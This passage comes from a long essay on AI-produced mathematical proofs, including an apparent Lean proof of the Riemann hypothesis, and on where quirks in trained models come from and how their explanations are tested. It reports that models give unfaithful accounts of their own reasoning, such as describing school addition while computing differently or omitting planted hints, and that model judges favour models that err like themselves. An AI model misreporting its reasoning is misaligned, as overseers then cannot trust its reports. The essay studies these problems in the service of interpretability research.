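| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Several steps, which it lists |
| Holtz's derivation | Short paper | The key arithmetic bound |

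The complete versions of the proof are code, and the versions written for people have gaps. Rubinstein and Holtz both leave out proofs on the arithmetic side. People can therefore explain why a bound of this kind would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but these accounts do not yet fully explain why the bound holds. Many mathematicians want to learn more. On 1 December, hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

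The method also seems to work on new problems. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom extended it to another version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although the result depends on three published theorems. A concept should help with new cases in this way, but a procedure that machines can adapt isn't yet an idea that a person can hold in mind.

### New ideas or new connections?

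Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. Zador recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, Tao predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

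The Lean and Mathlib communities, by contrast, refer to "the new ideas in this proof" and look forward to people explaining them. Both descriptions could be right, because a new way of connecting old theories is also a new idea. Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to the study of symmetry.

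There is better evidence about an earlier AI proof, because experts have analysed it in detail. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay away from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced no new concepts but revealed hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". That is the weakest grade of novelty, but another number theorist, Maksym Radziwiłł, described the implications as "staggering".

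Alpöge thinks that the right concepts are still missing. By McBurnett's account, he takes any real difficulty in a proof as a sign that mathematicians have set the problem up badly, so his proof would be something to draw better definitions from. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) gives an example of what a definition can do. He considers a theorem from one of his old papers his second-best result, although its proof takes only a few pages after the preliminaries. The hard part was finding a framework in which the theorem was easy to state. One of the definitions from that framework later helped him solve a well-known problem in his field. The natural slope is the same kind of contribution, but nobody has yet drawn a comparable definition from the Riemann proof.

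### When the written proof is a different proof

Publishing a readable paper with a checked proof may not solve the problem, because the two can contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a case (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, October 2026). In September, OpenAI had published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with both a written proof and a Lean proof. According to Torres's summary of the finding in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

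A much simpler theorem shows how this can happen. Suppose a written proof states that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even because one of them is divisible by 2 and the other by 3. The theorem is true but the reason is false, since 4 and 5 are consecutive and neither is divisible by 3. If an AI system tries to translate this argument into Lean, Lean will reject the false step. The system may then prove the theorem another way, such as by noting that one of the two numbers must be even. Lean accepts this new proof, and a reader may wrongly conclude that it has verified the written argument too.

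The checker guarantees that the theorem and its Lean proof are correct, but it doesn't check the accompanying text. That text looks like an account of the checked proof but may describe something else, which is the faithfulness problem from the first section. The finding of Bastounis and colleagues doesn't cast doubt on OpenAI's theorem, but it means that a mathematician who wants to learn why the theorem is true must check the written argument separately.

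Alpöge avoided the mismatch by releasing only the Lean code. The guides to his proof could reintroduce the mismatch, especially those that AI systems drafted, because compiling the code doesn't check an English summary of it. Naskręcki's guide reduces the risk by linking each step to the relevant lines of the Lean source, so a reader can compare the two. Experts could also translate a guide back into Lean step by step, without consulting the original code, and check whether the resulting proof compiles.

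Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, written without AI and released on the same day as Alpöge's proof, shows how useful that can be. It also claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. People could read the draft, but it did not prove the theorem, because the whole argument turned out to rest on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

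### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use for further work. In the past, a proof that met the first standard usually met the second, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding some of its ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a problem is not really solved until people have a proof that is both valid and intelligible.

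De Toffoli and Duede wrote this about Navier–Stokes and later applied a similar argument to the Riemann proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They add there that a proof normally lets people check a result for themselves without relying on anyone's word. Nobody can do that by reading 17 million lines. They credit formal proof with securing certainty, and they accept that an intelligible argument with gaps can be just as much of an obstacle. Masullo's draft is a good example.

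Their position is persuasive about what is missing, but "empty" is too strong. Mathematicians have spent more than a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition. People understand many of these consequences, even if they don't understand why the hypothesis is true.

Juhász, one of the mathematicians behind the natural slope, puts more weight on such gains. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematics should enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. He objects to proposals to reserve certain problems for people. He argues that if AI could find a cure for cancer within weeks, nobody would accept forgoing its help so that researchers could learn more by running the experiments themselves.

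Juhász wrote a month before the Riemann proof, and his argument assumes that AI will produce a proof people can read and study, not just an answer. He therefore disagrees with De Toffoli and Duede less than it first appears. He objects to keeping AI away from open problems, and they object to treating a problem as finished once AI has answered it, so one can accept both arguments.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. He ranked three AI-assisted proofs released at about the same time by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which people can read. The second was a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, whose strategy is broadly clear but which still needs a proper write-up. The proof about the Generalized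 Riemann Hypothesis was the least digested. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao said that finding the right proof of a result, not just the first one, is "the most valuable part of the entire process". He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, checking and improving proofs.

The evidence so far fits Tao's view better than the idea that a proof either gives understanding or does not. In its first two weeks, the Riemann proof went from an outline that experts could not follow to a map of its main stages and a version less than a hundredth of its original length, though the hardest part is still largely unexplained. AI may help explain the rest, but Tao describes its record on exposition as "decidedly mixed", because it tends to explain trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly.

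Some people expect new ideas to come from the code of a proof. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) draws on his doctoral research into how people understand computer programs, and suggests searching for equivalent versions of a proof that are shorter and easier to follow. A program could look for patterns of reasoning that recur in the code and replace each with a single reusable definition. Definitions that shorten the proof a great deal would be good candidates for new concepts.

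Sernau's version shows that much of the original could be cut, as Alpöge had expected when saying that most of it was probably unnecessary. But cutting unnecessary material does not by itself produce a new idea, and 76,000 lines are still far too many for anyone to reason with. Letovsky himself acknowledges that comprehensibility may depend on more than size. A definition extracted in this way would still have to help mathematicians prove something else, as the natural slope did.

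## Where do quirks of a model come from?

Most fields have nothing as strict as a proof checker, so researchers must look for a model's quirks themselves. Quirks can come from the data, the way the inputs are written, the training run, the method of explanation, or the model's own account of its reasoning. Each source has at least one well-documented case and a fairly simple check.

### Shortcuts in the data

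The invented hospital with two scanners has a close real counterpart. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two sources, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

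The network also did much worse on each of its own sources separately than on the two combined, scoring 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so harder images may not be the only reason for its lower score at Indiana. Much of its success on the combined images came from comparing patients across the two sources. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick one was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

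A second network identified the hospital correctly in more than 99.9% of images from both sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but cropping it out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether a network would use this information to predict disease. They put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two sources varied.

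| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the imbalance grew in either direction, the network did better on images from the sources it was trained on and worse on images from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are rough. But the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

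Testing at a new hospital exposed this shortcut, but it can miss others. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the design of published COVID-19 detectors, which took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. When the researchers swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predictions changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. But networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at any hospital. If either is related to the disease at both the old and the new hospital, the shortcut will work at both, and the outside test will not reveal it.

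A more direct check is to hide the part of the image where the disease should be and see whether the model still detects it. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from a public dataset. For all five conditions studied, networks trained on full images did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images that showed only the lungs. Some of this is legitimate, because an enlarged heart and some of the fluid that can collect around the lungs are visible outside them. The pneumonia result is harder to justify. A network trained and tested with a box covering the lungs still had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the X-ray view. When the researchers hid the relevant part of the eye in a test for glaucoma, the AUC dropped to 0.58, so a model can pass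 this check.

The check is less useful for discovery, because someone looking for an unknown sign of disease doesn't know where to put the box. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models predicted from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The shortcut is obvious in that case, but one that predicted arthritis ten years later might well get published. Researchers can instead change one feature at a time. *RoentMod* added signs of a single disease to normal chest X-rays, and existing models also gave higher scores for other diseases.

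### How the inputs are written

When a network does arithmetic, the base in which the numbers are written can itself create a pattern. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small networks to find the largest whole number that divides two given numbers, such as 6 for 12 and 18. The networks learned only from examples, with each number written as a string of digits.

A network that computed greatest common divisors in base 10 answered 84.7% of random pairs correctly but could handle only 13 of the first 100 possible divisors. The score can be high despite this because small divisors are much more common. The probability that two random numbers have the greatest common divisor k is about 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for 1, 15% for 2 and only 1.7% for 6.

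Charton found that the network outputs the largest common divisor it can recognise. In base 10, it can recognise the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. For 12 and 18, the largest of these that divides both numbers is 2, so the network outputs 2 instead of 6. The last digit of a number shows whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, while divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. Other bases make other divisors easy to recognise.

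| Correct answer | Answer in base 2 | Answer in base 10 | Answer in base 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

The rule describes the network almost perfectly. The network gives the same answer for 99.9% of pairs with the same greatest common divisor, and the rule predicts that answer. But someone who didn't know what the network was meant to compute could easily conclude that 2 and 5 are special to the problem, when they matter only because the numbers are written in base 10. One can check by retraining the network on the same numbers in another base and seeing whether the rule changes.

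Some of the quirk disappears with training. In base 1000, one network made no visible progress for about 100 rounds of training, then went from 0.2% to 93% correct on the divisor 3 within about five more rounds. Networks trained on sets with more small numbers and more large divisors handled up to 91 of the first 100 divisors. A pattern that comes from the encoding may therefore be strongest in a network that has had too little training or the wrong kind.

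In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 networks on a different problem, one for each number base from 2 to 57, and found a pattern that held when the base changed. The problem uses the Collatz sequence, which halves each even number and replaces each odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. Starting from 7, the sequence continues 11, 17, 26, 13. Given an odd number, the networks had to predict the number reached after all the rising steps and the halvings that follow, so the right answer for 7 is 13.

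Networks trained on the Collatz problem ranged in accuracy from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases such as 24 and 32, but they all learned the same groups of numbers in the same order. The numbers are grouped by how they end in binary, even for networks that never saw a binary digit. The base-11 network, for example, was almost always right on numbers whose binary form ends in 001 or 1011, and right less than 1% of the time on the rest. These endings determine how many rising steps and halvings the calculation needs. In binary, 7 is 111, and the three ones at the end mean three rising steps. The base affected how far each network got, but the order of learning came from the Collatz problem.

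### Many rules that fit the same data

Training rewards correct answers, and very different rules can give equally correct answers on the training data. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, or the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

One of Charton's experiments gives a clear example of a quirk. When every divisor was equally common in the training data, a base-10 network could not tell pairs with the divisors 1, 3, 7 and 9 apart, and no answer was a better guess than another. At one point in training, it answered 1 for all of them. Over the next few rounds, its answer changed to a mixture of 11 and 19, then 73, then 7, then 13. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single round, though the number of divisors that the network got right stayed at about 14. Anyone who studied the network in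 only one of those rounds would have found a definite but arbitrary rule.

The orbit experiment that Posner and colleagues cite against interpretability is a more realistic case. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

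To see whether the network had also learned gravity, they trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. They then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, much as Cranmer and colleagues did with their springs. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems, and none was close. One was

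F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. Another was

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

As a control, the researchers ran the same search on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found the correct law in all five samples.

A network can predict orbits without having learned the law of gravity, because a planet that has traced part of an ellipse will trace the rest. Kepler's ellipses gave good predictions long before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on records of the board game Othello. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves. Its original training had only required it to predict the next move.

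A formula search always returns something, so if the force predictions were poor, the five formulas may describe noise instead of rules that the network used. Even then, the network would not have learned gravity in any usable form. The result also doesn't show that networks can't learn gravity. Vafa and colleagues point to a 2023 study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

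One can check for this kind of quirk by repeating the whole procedure on a new sample or with a new training run. If the rule changes each time, as the features of sparse autoencoders partly do, it probably does not describe the problem itself. Getting the same rule again is more promising but does not rule out a quirk in the data, since five networks trained on the pneumonia images would presumably all learn to recognise the hospital.

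### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Some methods produce convincing explanations regardless of what the network has learned. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image model's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised one should change when the weights are replaced.

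The simplest map, the gradient, measures how much the answer changes when each pixel changes slightly. This map did change, as did the one from a method called GradCAM. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout. Its maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

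Other methods fell in between. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients over progressively stronger versions of the image. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, its map still showed the outline of the bird, so someone judging by eye would probably have noticed nothing wrong. But the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

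Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), disputes what the first test shows about guided backpropagation. It argues that the comparison must eliminate confounding factors, and describes several specially designed tasks on which guided backpropagation did as well as the ordinary gradient. This is a fair point about ranking the methods, because if a photo contains only a bird, a good map and a useless one may both highlight it. But the objection doesn't make an unchanged map better evidence of what a particular network has learned.

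*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to many other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found "active" parts of the salmon's brain because it tested many small regions without correcting for false positives.

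The equivalent for AI is to run the same method on copies of the network with random weights. Suppose a researcher makes B random copies and counts how many, c, give a result at least as strong as the trained network's. The probability of such a result by chance is then about

p = (1 + c) / (B + 1)

If 12 of 100 random copies do as well, p is 13/101, or about 0.13, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05. Even 20 copies can be enough to meet that standard, because if none does as well, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

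*Dead Salmons* applies this test to BERT, an older language model from Google. For each layer, a simple classifier used the internal representations to predict whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than on the 100 random copies. Without that comparison, a researcher could have reported that BERT represents sentiment. Words such as "terrible" are already in the input, and enough of that information survives a pass through random layers for a classifier to find it.

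Some results do pass the test. Information about the locations of places was again partly present in the input, but the later layers of a small trained language model did clearly better than random ones. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed.

Failing the test matters less if the aim is to learn about the texts. The words of a review show whether the reviewer liked the film, even if a random network also preserves that information. But the researcher no longer has a reason to think that the model learned it. This is a bigger problem for the claim that models contain concepts that people lack, especially since sparse autoencoders also find features that look meaningful in random networks.

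Comparing a model with random copies cannot show which of two good explanations is right. *Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example, a network that copies its input (0 or 1) into two units, A and B, and answers 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the network still gives the right answer, which suggests that A produces it. Switching off A suggests the same about B. Repeating these tests will never show which explanation is right. But if the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network answers 1, so B cannot be the whole explanation. Setting B to 1 instead shows that A cannot be the whole explanation either. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which of the many possible interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

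### What models write about themselves

Asking a model how it got its answer is much easier than tracing its computation, but the reply can be wrong. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with what they could trace inside the network. The network used two routes at once. One estimated the total at around 92, and the other determined that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together these give 95. But when asked how it did the sum, the model described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

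The school method is a correct way to add, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model used a different method. This is especially bad for anyone hoping to learn something new from the model, since they get a textbook method instead of the unfamiliar one it used. Models learn to explain from human writing, so they may well give such explanations most often when their own methods are least like ours.

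Anthropic's researchers needed tools for tracing the network to discover the mismatch. Those tools work on a simplified substitute for the network, so the account they give of the two routes needs separate checks, such as changing one route and seeing whether the answer changes as expected.

Planting a hint is a simpler check and doesn't require access to the network. If the hint changes the answer, the researcher knows one cause of that answer and can see whether the explanation mentions it. In Young's tests, the explanation often left the hint out. Such an explanation can still be convincing, even to another model.

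*Dead Salmons* argues that written explanations are especially prone to false positives, because many plausible stories fit any behaviour after the fact. The problem also affects explanations of some newer models, which carry out their intermediate reasoning steps as internal representations instead of text. Researchers have proposed accounts of how these steps lead to the answer, but later studies found that the steps often did not cause it.

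Planted hints also reveal only the omissions that someone thought to test for. A model might justify a hypothesis about a disease with several sentences of correct biochemistry when it actually got the idea from an obscure paper in its training data. Planting a hint about the user's favourite answer would not reveal that the model had drawn on the paper.

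## If one model's explanation convinces other models, is it about the problem?

A written explanation can misreport how a model reached its answer and still be true of the problem. Researchers can therefore set faithfulness aside and test whether the explanation helps other models or people. In the main study of this kind, published in January 2026, Pal and colleagues gave one model's chain of thought to other models and checked whether those models all reached the same answer. An explanation should be of little use to other models if it depends on a quirk of the first model, rather than on a pattern in the problem that any reader could use.

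### Swapping chains of thought

The study used five open models: Nemotron (1.5 billion adjustable numbers), OpenThinker (7 billion), OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion), and QwQ and DAPO (32 billion each). They answered two sets of 100 questions. In the medical set, taken from MedCalc-Bench, a model calculates a clinical value, such as a risk score, from a patient's notes. In the other set, Instruction Induction, a model gets five pairs of inputs and outputs and has to state the rule that connects them. The researchers used eight existing kinds of rule and added twelve of their own, such as "find the smallest even number and return its square root".

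A reasoning model writes its chain of thought between two markers and then answers. Researchers can put any text between those markers, and Pal and colleagues tried four options:

1. no text at all, so that the model had to answer straight away
2. the model's own chain of thought
3. another model's chain of thought
4. an "ensembled" chain of thought, which several models wrote together

A model could score well by copying an answer stated in the text. To prevent this, another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, deleted every sentence that gave the result and left the rest unchanged.

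Cross-model consistency is how often different models give the same answer after reading the same explanation. For a problem x and an explanation z,

consistency = average of I(lᵢ(x | z), lⱼ(x | z)) over all pairs of models i and j

where lᵢ(x | z) is model i's answer to x after reading z. On the medical questions, I is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Five models make ten pairs, so if four models agree and the fifth differs, six pairs match and consistency is 60%. The answers in the other set are sentences, so I is a score for how similar two sentences are, and consistency is an average similarity.

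### Writing an explanation together

The ensembled text grows a few words at a time. Some models act as generators and another as the evaluator.

1. The generators read the problem and the text so far, and propose short continuations of at most 15 tokens each.
2. The evaluator calculates how surprising it finds each one.
3. The least surprising continuation joins the text, and the process starts again. It ends when a generator signals that the reasoning is complete or the text reaches a maximum length.

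The measure of surprise is called perplexity. If the evaluator gives the m tokens of a continuation the probabilities p₁ to pₘ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ))^(1/m)

A two-token continuation with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. With probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, so the evaluator would keep the first continuation.

This should remove wording that only one model would use. It may also remove new ideas, because a model trained on existing text will often assign a low probability to a continuation that contains one. For example, an evaluator trained on human games would presumably have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. The evaluator may also favour models like itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled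 their own, after accounting for accuracy.

### More agreement than accuracy

Shared explanations raised consistency between models on the medical questions from a baseline of 25% to 66%. A single model that answered the same question twice, once with random sampling and once without, gave matching answers only 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. Different models that read the same text could therefore agree more often than one model agreed with itself. On the rule-finding questions, ensembled text raised consistency from 54% to 62%.

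Accuracy improved much less. The table shows the share of medical questions that the models got right, with stated answers removed from the text.

| Text the models read | Nemotron | GPT-OSS | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Their own | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron's | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| OpenThinker's | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS's | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
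| QwQ's | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| DAPO's | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Best ensemble | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Text from the stronger models helped the weakest model a lot, but GPT-OSS never did better with text than without it. Reading Nemotron's reasoning cut GPT-OSS's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.24.

Many of the matching answers must have been wrong. Two models can match on a right answer only if both are right, so the share of pairs that do can't exceed the average accuracy. Consistency was 66% and accuracy was no higher than 40%, so at least 26% of all pairs agreed on a wrong answer.

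For example, suppose an explanation defines body mass index as weight divided by height, and includes the patient's weight, 80 kg, and height, 2 m. It doesn't include an answer, but any competent reader will get 40. The correct answer is 20, because the correct formula divides weight by height squared. The table below uses this example and three other invented questions.

| Correct answer | Answers of the five models | Matching pairs | Right answers |
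|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| 12 | 15, 15, 15, 9, 9 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | | 30 of 40 (75%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Formulas probably account for much of the agreement in the real study too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found that the benchmark mostly tests whether a model remembers the formula and can do the arithmetic. When the prompt included the formula, one mid-range model's accuracy rose from 52% to 82%. An explanation that contains a formula, right or wrong, therefore gives other models much of what they lack. Krohn-Grimberghe also estimated that a stronger model, GPT-5.2, could reach 95% to 97% with the formula supplied, so an accuracy of 0.40 is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

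Some answers that the models agreed on may have been marked wrong when they were right. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, concluded that at least 27% of the benchmark's test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Pal and colleagues repeated their analysis with a corrected version and found the same trends in consistency. But consistency measures only how much the models agree with each other, so the corrected answers could still change the accuracy figures and the share of agreement that was mistaken.

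### Training and readers' preferences

Pal and colleagues also trained two small models on the medical questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They then gave each trained model's reasoning to the original five models.

| Model that wrote the text | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the five readers | Consistency of the five readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled model, before | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
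| DeepSeek distilled model, after | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2, before | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2, after | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Llama improved on every measure. The DeepSeek model's reasoning made its readers agree far more often without making them more accurate, so higher consistency doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. The DeepSeek model's starting consistency was unusually low, at 11% against a baseline of 25%, so some of the rise may have happened only because its text stopped confusing the readers.

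Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare also rated four kinds of explanation for clarity, ease of following and their own confidence in understanding them. They tended to prefer the kinds that made models more consistent with each other, and consistency predicted their ratings better than accuracy did. But a trend across four kinds of explanation is weak evidence. The researchers also judged the explanations without using them to solve problems, because many lacked the medical expertise. In the study of vision models, people's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, and it may be here too.

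Human preference isn't an independent check on an explanation either. *Arguments that Alter Minds* reports that justifications written by GPT-4o shifted how plausible both people and language models found the answers to common-sense questions. If the same persuasive writing sways both people and models, they will agree whether or not the argument is sound.

### What one model passes to another

A shared explanation could bring models to the same answer by almost revealing it, by supplying a useful method, or by prompting them to use what they already know. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They cut a stronger model's chain of thought into ten parts and showed weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. The weaker models either had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning first.

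On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the weaker models solved 16% to 46% alone. With the full text, they came on average within 0.2 percentage points of the model that wrote it. But they were mostly copying. When they had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only when the text already contained the answer.

When the weaker models could keep reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came before the text revealed the answer. The researchers looked at 494 partial texts that helped a model solve a problem it couldn't solve alone. About half offered a general approach, such as a way to divide the problem into cases, and about half offered intermediate results. A language model sorted the texts, and the researchers agreed with it in 42 of the 50 cases they checked. An approach may be useful for other problems, as a concept should be, while an intermediate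 result usually applies only to one problem.

In Pal and colleagues' study, the borrowed text replaced the model's own reasoning, so their setup is closer to the version where models had to answer at once. They removed the stated answers from the text. With GPT-OSS's text, this lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, Nemotron, from 0.39 to 0.26 and changed the other four models' scores by 0.05 or less. But deleting the final number leaves in a calculation that is one step from complete, as the body mass index example shows.

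Wrong reasoning also transfers well between models. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, gave chains of thought from four models to seven others. The receiving models reached the same conclusion as the source model on 80% to 97% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then added a deliberate logical error to the reasoning and tested it on questions that the receiving models had answered correctly without help. On average, the flawed text overturned 28% to 49% of those correct answers. Llama 3.1, the largest receiving model, was more easily misled than a model a fifth of its size. About a quarter of the flawed texts in a checked sample were incoherent, so some answers may have changed because the text was confusing. Even so, a model's agreement with an explanation is poor evidence that the explanation is right.

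A true explanation can also fail to transfer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* notes that a text can be coherent at each point and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. In *Reasoning Relay*, a small Gemma model took over a much larger Llama model's reasoning a quarter of the way through. Accuracy was 36%, compared with 61% when the Llama model finished its own work. The study attributes such losses to differences in reasoning habits between model families, but the difference in size could be enough to explain this one. A low consistency score can therefore mean either that the explanation depends on a quirk or that the models reading it are too weak to follow it.

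### Models that make the same mistakes

Agreement is most informative when the models would otherwise make different mistakes. Five copies of the same model might agree perfectly but provide no more evidence than one. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their test can fail if the models share a bias towards a particular explanation. At least three of their five models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen.

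Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models tested on a different set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

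Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong options tempt nearly everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models. They took all pairs of answers in which at least one model was wrong, and measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer. They then calculated

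κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The expected share allows for how often each model is wrong and how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. Suppose two models are each wrong on 40% of questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 16% of questions and at least one on 64%, so both would be wrong in a quarter of the cases where at least one is. If other models' wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, the expected share is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. An observed share of 0.27 would then give a κ of 0.14, which is about the average that Tieman and Markou found. The correction makes the overlap in errors look much smaller but doesn't remove it. Some of the remaining overlap will come from questions that are hard for every model.

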